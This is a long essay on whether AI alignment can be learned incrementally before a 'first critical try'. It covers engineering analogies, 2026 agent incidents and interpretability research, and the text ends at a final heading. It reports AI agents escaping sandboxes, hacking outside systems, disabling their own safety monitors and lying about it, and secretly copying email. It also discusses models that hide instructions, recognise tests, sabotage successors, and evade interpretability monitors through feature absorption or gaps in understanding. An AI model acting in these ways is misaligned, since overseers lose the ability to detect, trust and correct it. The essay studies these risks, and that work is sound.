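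Retries make success on a hard problem much more likely. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, engineers who can survive their failures and make five independent attempts have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. In practice retries help even more, because people learn from each failure. If the chance of success rises by ten percentage points after every failed attempt, from 30% on the first to 70% on the fifth, the chance of succeeding within five attempts is 97%.

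Preparation on weaker systems could raise the 30%. Suppose that success requires solving ten separate problems, and that the chance of solving each is just under 89%, which gives 30% overall. If earlier work raises the chance for every problem to 99%, the single attempt has a 90% chance of success. If only five of the problems show up in weaker systems, the same work raises the overall chance to 52%, and even perfect solutions to those five would raise it only to 55%.

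Yudkowsky's guess was close to this second case. He thought perhaps half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would appear only after AI systems had begun deceiving their developers. Researchers could try to produce these later problems early, in a laboratory. He thought this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous ones and the laboratory versions were similar enough to the real ones for the solutions to carry over.

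Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often went from saying that there is one critical try to saying that nobody can learn anything about alignment before it. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had only doubted whether people would learn enough, not whether they could learn anything. The disagreement is mostly about how many of the ten problems show up early, and nobody can work out that number from historical examples.

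### Probes, reactors and computer security

Yudkowsky and Soares developed the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Adler's review quotes them as saying that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, the system would succeed if it tried, so every method must already be in place and working. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the three kinds of engineering that the book compares to this problem.

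Space probes are difficult because defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach the machine. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) gives the example of Viking 1, which had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its designers had expected something to go wrong, so they had made it possible to update the lander's software by radio. In November 1982 controllers sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and controllers never regained contact.

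A reader objected that more care on the ground could have prevented that mistake. The loss of the Mars Observer is a better example of a failure that tests are likely to miss. The $813 million probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to start orbiting Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could test the probe in a vacuum chamber on Earth, but they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness after the stress of a launch.

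The second comparison is with nuclear reactors, where a reaction can grow faster than people can respond. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each generation is 1% larger than the last, the reaction doubles in about 70 generations, but if each is 1% smaller, it halves in about the same number. A generation can last less than a thousandth of a second. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a similarly small change could let an AI system escape its developers' control. Adler adds that nuclear engineers know exactly when a reaction will start to grow, whereas nobody knows at what point an AI system becomes immensely dangerous.

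Knowing the threshold isn't always enough to prevent an accident. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had worked out before the 1986 explosion how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under those conditions. The authorities thought the repair was too expensive and told operators to avoid the conditions instead, but the control panel did not display the number they needed to do so. If this account is right, Chernobyl resembles the steamboats, where people took decades to apply what researchers had found.

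In computer security, defences have to hold against an intelligent opponent who looks for cases the designers missed. With a superintelligence, the opponent might be the system itself. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with what a system does if its training has already failed, so Quintin Pope's point that nobody searches for gaps in a training method does not answer their concern.

Kraus thinks the comparisons make the case for extreme difficulty look stronger than it is, since other comparisons suggest less difficulty. Nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, whereas the predecessors of a superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Having only one attempt also doesn't determine how likely it is to succeed. A commenter noted that each side in a war often has one chance to get its main plan right, but one side usually wins. The comparison with probes understates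 Yudkowsky's point in one respect because, as Adler notes, a space agency that loses a probe can try again after a few years' work, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

Another commenter restated the argument in terms of control theory. Any controlled system fails when it goes off course faster than the controller can correct it. Viking's controllers lost the ability to make corrections, and the Mars Observer had no sensor to show its controllers the leak. A superintelligence might cause both problems, because it could act faster than people can respond and hide what it was doing. Kwa was right that engineers need to know how controllers fail, but the PID controller on his rocket works only if its measurements are accurate and its commands get through.

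### The sharp left turn

Safety methods developed on today's AI would be more likely to work on superintelligence if AI systems changed only slightly along the way. Soares instead expects a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system masters subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its alignment does not extend to them.

His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured the human ancestors who passed on the most genes. They knew nothing about genes, but hunger and sexual desire led them to survive and reproduce. This worked well enough until humans became much more intelligent. They could then have made spreading their genes their goal, but they invented condoms so that they could have sex without reproducing. Their abilities carried over much better, since people reached the Moon although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers.

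Soares argues that an AI system's abilities improve together because very different tasks all teach it to reason accurately, just as counting apples and counting bricks both teach arithmetic. Nothing comparable corrects its goals, because a system can understand the world perfectly and still pursue the wrong thing. Greater ability may even undo earlier training. A weak system might learn to let people switch it off, but as it grows stronger it could work out that it will not achieve its goal once it is off.

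Evolution is a single case, however, and Kraus points out that it had no supervising engineer who could stop the process, run tests and change the design. The theory is also hard to test in advance. Soares wrote that he would not count a language model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence against it, and he admitted that doubters would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that passed certain unspecified levels of ability without a sharp left turn.

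Writers disagree about whether gradual progress would remove the first critical try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, says that the book's main argument does not require AI to improve itself quickly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately told a story about systems that could not improve themselves much until people had already lost control. Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect such a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI past the point of no return. Without that break, developers could keep adjusting their methods as they went along.

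AI progress can be gradual and still reach a point where a failure is irreversible. Gradual progress would give developers more warning and more time to stop before that point, provided that they notice the warnings and are willing to stop.

### Tests and successors

Unlike a boiler, an AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected. MIRI's *The Problem* cites a 2024 experiment at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model secret instructions during training. The model did not reveal them when evaluators tested it, and it reasoned, though not very competently, about when to lie.

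People have designed machines to fool inspectors before. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had noticed something was wrong when they measured the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads. With AI, the concern is that a system could learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and that developers might find it hard to imitate ordinary use in their tests.

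Developers can learn almost nothing from a passed test if a misaligned system can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose they think a new system has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that an aligned system would pass their tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to about 1%. If it would recognise the tests and pass 90% of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 19%.

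An AI system can also influence the design of its successor. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, doubts that any single new model will suddenly become able to take over the world. He worries more that a misaligned model would sabotage safety research. Developers will very probably use such a model to help design its successor, and it could make the successor serve its own goals instead of the developers' goals. The model would not have to do anything dramatic itself, because a more capable successor could act later, perhaps after people had given such systems a great deal of power over the economy.

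In this account, the critical try could happen during ordinary research, with no obvious sign of failure such as an explosion or a lost signal. The developers might see a new model pass its tests and carry on, unaware that they had already lost their chance to correct the mistake.

### Why the hard problems may still be ahead

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger wrote that most current models seemed pretty well aligned. He was still very worried about the future because he thought developers had so far faced only the easy versions of alignment problems.

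One of these problems is overseeing a system that is smarter than its overseers. People could still check what the models of 2025 had done by reading records of their actions. Some records were long enough that help from another model was useful, but they contained nothing that people were fundamentally unable to understand. This may already be changing, as GPT-6 Astra is reportedly harder to monitor.

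The other problem is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. In early 2024, Hubinger listed three ways training might go wrong and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. Developers first train a language model to predict text and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results.

| How training might produce a misaligned system | Estimate in early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
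|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, since larger models have not shown it |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a harmful character the model can imitate | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Has barely come up, because developers have done little training of this kind |

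The harmful characters that researchers had found so far tended to be easy to spot. Models wrote out their bad reasoning where people could read it, or did something melodramatic, such as blackmail, which Hubinger traced to fiction about AI. He expected more capable models to be able to imitate a more realistic character and hide it better, based on their own guess about how a misaligned superintelligence would behave. A critic replied that developers would have to push a model very hard to bring out such a character, because the training data contains no examples of real superintelligence. Hubinger answered that developers will be pushing very hard.

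He was most concerned about long tasks. A company might want an AI system that can run a business for years, and training for that job would reward it for acquiring money and influence and for staying in operation. A system with goals of its own might then pretend to share its developers' goals so that they would not change it. It would earn the same rewards as an aligned system, so rewarding good results would not correct it.

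Hubinger agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will eventually have to rely on training whose results they can't fully check, but he is more hopeful about research. He wants researchers to deliberately build misaligned models, so that the researchers know the right answer in advance and can test whether their methods find it. He thinks the problem of long tasks is just becoming possible to study this way. If he is right, this research could turn some of the late problems in the earlier calculation into early ones. It is the clearest case so far of research that fits Kwa's pattern and also accounts for the first critical try.

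### Brakes for a steam carriage

Hubinger wrote that if alignment only requires training away faults that people can easily detect, it belongs at the easy end of Olah's scale, near the steam engine, and that he did not expect developers to fail. Michael Dickens disagreed, arguing in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that people could easily die from a problem no harder than that.

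Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698. In 1769, after four years of work, the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, and he is said to have crashed it into a wall. Dickens notes that earlier steam-powered devices had never needed brakes. He asks readers to imagine that they are designing the vehicle in 1765 and will die if they get anything wrong. They could study every pump ever built and still not learn that the vehicle needs brakes.

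Dickens thinks AI developers could make a similar mistake. They might align a system that is almost powerful enough to be dangerous, then build a stronger one on which the same methods fail for some minor reason. They could fix the fault with a little tinkering, but the new system is clever enough to pass their tests and escape before they do. He adds that a company could fail by rushing, even if it knew what to do. If alignment turned out to be easy and the methods did carry over, he would still put the chance of extinction from misalignment at about 10%.

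Several commenters thought that Dickens had misread the scale. One interpreted it as a measure of the total effort, of any kind, that alignment will take. On that reading, if developers have to foresee every fault before their only attempt, that work makes alignment harder than the steam engine was. Another took Hubinger's steam-engine world to be one in which developers do not have to get everything right on the first try. On either reading, the problem that Dickens called easy is harder than the steam engine was.

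They are probably right about the scale, but Dickens's example still shows that a problem's difficulty depends on how many attempts people get. Cugnot needed only to add brakes, and one crash was enough to show that. A careful designer might also have thought of brakes by considering carts on a steep hill. Someone with only one attempt would have had to study both carts and earlier steam engines, since both were simpler machines related to the steam carriage.

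A commenter also objected that Dickens shows only that a new and fatal fault is possible at any step, yet calls it likely. Developers will train many smaller systems before the largest one, the commenter argued, and if the last several steps brought no catastrophic surprise, that is some reason to expect none from the next. This reasoning is sensible, but suspension-bridge designers might have reasoned the same way in 1939, the year before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

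### The case for learning along the way

A critic of Hubinger's essay answered the whole objection most directly. The critic argued that alignment is easier than people feared because developers can fail at it many times and still be all right, just as engineers can build the next bridge differently after one falls. In the critic's view, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far become more capable in small steps. The critic expected AI to take between five and twenty years to pass through the range of human intelligence, which pessimists had once imagined would take minutes.

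Gradual progress would also help people catch dangerous behaviour while it was still clumsy. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher, suggested that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were any good at it. Joe Carlsmith, who has written at length about first critical tries, added that developers might catch AI systems attempting to take over and learn from that. Another commenter observed that an AI system trying to seize power is also making a first attempt at something difficult. If it fails, people get a second chance, although a later system could try again.

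Hubinger replied to his critic that capabilities grow exponentially, so each generation might be further ahead of the last and harder to oversee. Someone who had worked on an index of AI capabilities answered that this depends on the units. If three successive models can complete tasks that take a person one, two and four hours, the second gap is twice the first in hours, but the gaps are equal in doublings. The index has risen at a fairly steady rate. Neither measure directly shows whether people, with help from one generation of AI, can still judge the work of the next.

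If the optimists are right, developers should be able to notice failures, work out what caused them and prevent similar ones. The events of 2026 were an early test of whether they could.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into the AI company Hugging Face. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by an employee of a security company, reports that OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Anthropic then found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during similar evaluations.

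As the optimists had predicted, these failures were survivable and people learned about them, though not always quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the intrusion at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists incidents that took longer to be reported. AI agents tried to hack into a Canadian government website in May and June, and outside researchers reported it to the government at the end of September. Anthropic disclosed in October that a Claude model had sent a false tip about a murder to a Philadelphia police website in July.

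The laboratories responded. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, and that its newer models were less prone to destructive actions. OpenAI delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

But related failures continued. In October, less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring while doing internal coding work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) says one agent apparently treated an instruction not to send chat messages as permission to switch off security alerts. The other removed its own monitor and then told a programmer that it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents starting software with the monitoring turned off. The company said it did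 not yet have a satisfying explanation.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. If so, a fix for one fault caused another, much as the battery update did on Viking 1.

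The developers may have learned something despite the incidents on this list. Steamboat explosions kept rising for years while the risk per mile fell. If companies ran three times as many agents in October as in July and had twice as many incidents, the rate per agent would have fallen by a third. None of the reports includes the figures needed to calculate that rate, and companies that look harder for incidents will also find more of them.

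The causes also varied. According to a TechRadar article, some agents had exploited weaknesses to get out, while others had been told they were in a simulation when a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Better security could prevent many such failures without making the AI systems better aligned. The episodes are therefore stronger evidence about how well companies contain their agents than about what those agents would do with much greater power.

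Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the July attack a significant loss of control and warns that such events could spread from computer networks to financial markets. Even so, people were still there to investigate the incidents of 2026, as they were after the early boiler explosions, and that similarity matters most to the optimists. Boilermakers fitted valves and plugs before anyone knew why boilers burst, and the investigators are in a similar position, since OpenAI cannot yet explain why its agents switched off their monitors. This kind of failure is also unusually hard to learn from, because a developer whose monitors are off may survive it without finding out that it happened.

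## Interpretability: has each step led to the next?

Kwa and his critics can each choose examples from engineering history, such as rockets and bridges, that support their side, but Kwa also gave an example from AI safety, interpretability. Researchers have worked on interpretability for more than ten years and have often written down what they hoped a piece of work would lead to. One of them, Evan Hubinger, described the whole sequence of steps in advance.

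### Hubinger's eight levels

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) describes eight problems and marks which ones he thought researchers would have to solve before others.

| Level | What researchers would be able to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand most of the main parts of a trained model |
| 2 | Explain why training produced those parts |
| 3 | Train a part of a model to look right to their tools, and have it really be right |
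| 4 | Find out whether something exists anywhere in a model that isn't trying to hide it |
| 5 | Explain how such a thing developed during training, again if the model isn't hiding it |
| 6 | Reliably train unwanted mechanisms out of a whole model that isn't deceptive |
| 7 | Do what level 5 requires even if the model is trying to hide |
| 8 | Train the deception away |

At the first three levels, researchers can choose a part of the network and explain it. From level 4 onwards, they have to support claims about the whole network. Evidence about one part is enough to show that it detects wheels, but a single exception would disprove the claim that no part is planning a deception. If researchers understood 99% of a network with a million parts, the exception could still be in any of the remaining 10,000.

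Hubinger uses "deceptive" narrowly, for a model that understands its training well enough to act aligned in order to get through it. He thought level 6 would bring alignment within reach, even though it doesn't cover such models. Developers could look for something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead, and train it away before any deception began. This would fail if a model could learn to deceive without that prerequisite.

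Kwa called level 7 "just a harder version of levels 1-5". By the definitions, he was right, since level 7 is level 5 without the condition that the model isn't hiding anything. But Hubinger's tech tree treats that condition as very important. At level 6, the tools have to withstand gradient descent, the training procedure that improves a network through many small adjustments. At level 7, they have to withstand a model that may be as clever as a person and knows that interpretability exists. Hubinger gave some reasons why gradient descent might be harder to withstand, including its direct access to the network's internals, but he thought the model would be worse. It could resolve to behave well until something very strange happened, and not think about it otherwise. It would not need to know how a network encodes its thoughts, just as a person might learn to beat a lie detector by reading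 about how the machine works.

Whether the difference is one of degree depends on how completely researchers can understand a network. If they understood every part and how the parts interact, a deceptive model could not conceal its deception, and level 7 would be the completion of the same work. If they can only understand most of the network, more work helps a lot against faults that occur in random places, but perhaps very little against a model that uses the remaining gaps. Kwa's claim therefore holds only if researchers can reach something close to complete understanding, which was also the field's original goal.

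One reader noted another weakness of the tree, that it ignores how AI models will change. Researchers could probably reach level 6 quickly for small networks that recognise handwritten digits, but the reader doubted that this would help anyone understand a language model.

### From neurons to features

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recounts the field's history, in which he took part. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers mostly studied networks that classify images, and found that some individual neurons (the network's basic computing units) responded to things people have words for. One neuron that detected cars responded when other neurons detected wheels in the lower part of the car, so researchers could explain how neurons worked together as well as what each one did.

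Anthropic's researchers turned to language models in 2021. They soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns, along with a few neurons that represented recognisable words or ideas. But most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated things. The researchers attributed this to what they called superposition, where a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept with a combination of neurons.

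A network with only two neurons can store three concepts this way. Think of the two activations as coordinates on a flat page, and give each concept an arrow of length 1, with the arrows 120 degrees apart:

(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2)

A concept's reading is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by the matching coordinate of the concept's arrow, with a negative sum counted as zero. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −½ and −½, so only the first concept registers. If the first two are present, both register at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and nothing registers. The method works when few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of text, because most sentences involve very few of the concepts a model represents. It also prevents anyone from understanding such a network by studying its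 neurons one at a time.

The neuron was a good unit for image networks but a poor one for language models, so the earlier method did not transfer, although the idea of finding meaningful units and then tracing the connections between them did. Olah had also hoped that interpretation would get easier for a while as networks improved. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger's account of what Olah believed when Olah worked at OpenAI, reports his guess that medium-sized networks are confusing because they lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He expected concepts to become clearer up to about human level and to be clear but alien beyond it. His evidence was that the image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, a weaker one.

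### Sparse autoencoders

To separate the mixed concepts, several groups of researchers borrowed a technique from signal processing called the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to describe the activations of a larger one. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the standard form. If h is a list of D activations from one layer of a language model, the autoencoder computes

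z = f(W_e·h + b_e)

ĥ = g(W_d·z + b_d)

where z is a much longer list of K numbers, called features, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from them. The functions f and g are fixed and simple, and f often just replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two tables of numbers W_e and W_d and the offsets b_e and b_d, and leaves the language model alone. A common version of the training goal is to minimise

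‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_K|)

The first part measures how much ĥ differs from h. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes the use of features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each set of activations with only a few of its many features. Researchers then name a feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, or ask another AI model to do so.

This formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains the hope that if only a few features are active at a time, each will correspond to a specific concept. But the penalty on active features can also work against this. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "elephant" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with one feature for each has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 whenever an elephant comes up. If it instead represented elephants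 with a single feature halfway between the two directions, with a strength of √2, the penalty would be about 1.4. It would reconstruct the activations equally well, but its "animal" feature would no longer activate for elephants. Researchers call this feature absorption. For the same reason, someone monitoring a "deception" feature could miss a common kind of deception.

In 2023 the technique was promising enough to revive the hope of complete understanding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that the technique's features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods. The paper expressed the hope that this was a step towards an ambitious dream of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model would not do anything dangerous, such as deceive people. That dream is close to what Kwa's claim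 about level 7 requires.

The technique did scale. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls the excitement over a feature for "God" in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. In 2024 Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty on feature activity with a rule that only a fixed number of features could be active, which made training easier to control. The OpenAI team found that results improved smoothly as the autoencoders grew, and so did most of its measures of feature quality. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. The method transferred in the strict sense, since researchers kept the same basic formula and changed the size and settings, much as engineers do with PID control.

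The list was still far from complete. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the 30 million on the list would be at most 3% of them. Researchers could at least check some features by changing them. When Anthropic turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This effect is much better evidence of what the feature represents than a plausible label alone, because the model behaved as the label predicted.

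### Tracing circuits

Once researchers had identified features, they could return to the question they had asked about cars and wheels. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced circuits, which are groups of features that affect one another, through the steps of a single answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". According to *J-Space* (2026), an article for general readers, the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model planned ahead when writing poetry and how it used the same concepts in several languages.

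This step clearly depended on the one before. A diagram of how jumbled neurons affect one another would have been unreadable, so the researchers needed a relative of the sparse autoencoder to replace the neurons with features. It also kept that step's faults. If a concept is missing from the features, it will be missing from the circuit, and a tidy diagram may leave out part of the process. By 2025 researchers had found only a small number of circuits, mostly by hand, while Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

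### The search for a planted fault

Finding circuits does not by itself make a model safer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tested whether their tools could help, using an experiment based on an "auditing game" that Olah's team had played at OpenAI. In the game, one researcher secretly alters a network, perhaps so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then has to work out what changed by looking inside the network, without seeing its mistakes.

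In the 2025 version, a red team gave a language model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to find the fault. More than one succeeded, and Amodei writes that some made productive use of interpretability tools. This doesn't show that they needed the tools. To measure how much the tools contributed, researchers would have to compare equally skilled teams with equal time, some with the tools and some without.

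Even so, the experiment is a harder test than the work on circuits. A blue team can't choose a part that is easy to explain, because the fault could be anywhere. In 2022, Hubinger recommended auditing games for this reason, as a way to work on level 4 before researchers had finished the levels below it. But the planted fault did not require the model to understand the audit or to plan how to get through it. Finding such a fault is progress on level 4 but gives little evidence about level 7.

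### Google DeepMind's comparison

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who had put a great deal of work into sparse autoencoders, gave them a more demanding test. The researchers reasoned that if the autoencoders were going to be useful for ambitious purposes later, they should already let people do something new. The team chose the task of detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the user has added a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's refusals.

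The standard tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers use labelled examples to choose weights w and an offset b, so that the score w·h + b is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. A probe takes very little compute, but it detects only what researchers already had examples of. The team thought an autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

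The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as ones asking the model to repeat a harmful request in capital letters. They scored each method by the probability that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ordinary linear probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.

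A probe that used a single feature did much worse and couldn't fit its training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on prompts like those in its training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. To see whether the autoencoder was losing information, the researchers then trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ. This probe's performance dropped by 0.04 to 0.05 on the unfamiliar prompts. If the drop is on the same scale, the probe went from misranking one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty.

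The team couldn't tell why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may be one that the autoencoders failed to learn. The features did help the team notice that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data before running the comparison. The correction slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the wrong thing.

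Other studies mostly found the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders in conditions where concepts are hard to detect, expecting them to have an advantage. The autoencoders did better than other methods on some datasets, but adding them to those methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers admitted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had misled them at first, and that the advantage disappeared when they tried hard to find a good simpler method. Two of them also worked on the DeepMind study, so the two results are not fully independent. Smith and colleagues also mention an Apollo Research study in which linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting deceptive behaviour, and an Anthropic study in which autoencoders did slightly better at detecting misuse of biology.

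*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that part of the problem was how people measured progress. On artificial data for which the researchers knew the true features, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. This can happen because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same data fairly well. On real activations, versions with partly random features seemed as interpretable as properly trained ones. The smooth improvements that OpenAI's team reported in 2024 were real, but they did not necessarily mean that autoencoders were getting better at finding the concepts a model uses.

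### The turn to practical goals

DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing autoencoders because so few people had found a convincing use for them after so much work. The team did not think they were useless, and said that no single negative result would have persuaded it. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, the team went further and gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. It now picks a practical task related to the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest method first, and develops new methods only when simple ones have failed.

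In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, gives an example from Anthropic. Researchers there were dealing with Claude Sonnet's ability to recognise tests, and they steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. Nanda points out that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Steering could help developers learn substantially more from a test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned. If a misaligned system could recognise the tests, a pass would barely lower that chance. If steering made a misaligned system pass only 40% of the time, while an aligned one still passed 95% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 10%. Developers wouldn't need a complete account of the model for this, but they would need steering that stops it recognising tests without changing much else.

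Some researchers think the team has drawn the wrong lesson. A commenter on the December post argued that people can almost never say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* says that judging interpretability against methods that need fewer resources rewards whatever passes that comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. It also criticises Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence in their output.

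The boiler experiments give the critics some support, because Evans's safety guard failed while the knowledge behind it lasted. But the Franklin Institute could check its understanding of one boiler by blowing up another. Interpretability researchers rarely know the true answer, and practical tasks are one of the few ways they can find out that they are wrong. DeepMind's test showed them this about a technique that had seemed to improve every year.

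### Words a model is ready to use

Ambitious work continued elsewhere. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain does most of its work automatically but makes a small part of it widely available for speech and deliberate thought. The researchers claim to have found something that works similarly in language models.

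Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the researchers measured how activations affect the model's later output and averaged the effect over many contexts. For example, if a pattern of activations tends to make the word "Paris" more likely later on, the lens maps it to "Paris", even if the model hasn't used the word yet. The researchers call the set of such patterns the J-space.

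Like steering and linear probes, the lens relies on the assumption that a concept is a direction in the activations. It picks out only what the model is ready to put into words, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to account for everything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares what the lens picks out to the brain activity that people can describe and control.

If the comparison is sound, it bears on level 7. A model could hide a plan in any part that researchers don't understand, but a complicated plan might require deliberate reasoning and so have to pass through the J-space. Researchers would then have much less to watch. Most of a model's processing lies outside the J-space, though, and a habit learned in training might never pass through it. The model Hubinger imagined, which doesn't think about deception until something strange happens, would show no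 sign of it in the J-space before then.

Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, have examined the work. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes several rounds of discussion with one of Anthropic's researchers in May and June, during which Anthropic added to its report, partly in response to their questions. This review was more searching than most papers receive, but it doesn't replace having another laboratory repeat the experiments.

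### How much understanding is enough?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that interpretability was too far from its goal. He compared it to trying to make a nuclear reactor safe by doing basic physics with particle colliders, two hours before someone starts the reactor. He was glad people were doing the work, especially if there turned out to be plenty of time, but he doubted that anyone would understand a model like "GPT-7" well enough. He was more enthusiastic about a paper on detecting whether a model is being honest, work closer to what DeepMind's team does now.

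Two years later, Amodei agreed that time was short but drew the opposite conclusion. He wanted something like a medical scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including a tendency to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on having it between 2030 and 2035, but he also thought that AI systems as capable as a country of geniuses could exist by 2026 or 2027. He therefore called for more researchers, and for export controls on chips so that democracies could use part of their lead to give interpretability time to catch up. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Amodei knows the research well, but he is also an interested party, since he wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage.

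Nanda once hoped to understand models fully. In July 2025 he told Robert Wiblin that this now seemed out of reach, but that interpretability could still be useful alongside other methods. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying he sees no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. The summary of Wiblin's interview describes the more modest aim as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time.

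That would be enough to catch many faults. If a tool detects a bad thought 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and the thought occurs three times, the chance of missing it every time is 0.19³, or about 0.7%. But this assumes the misses are independent. If the model keeps the thought among the 10% of concepts the tool never detects, the tool will miss it every time. Nanda's aim is therefore reasonable for models that aren't hiding anything, but protection against a deceptive model has to come from the other methods.

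### What survived, and what remains untested

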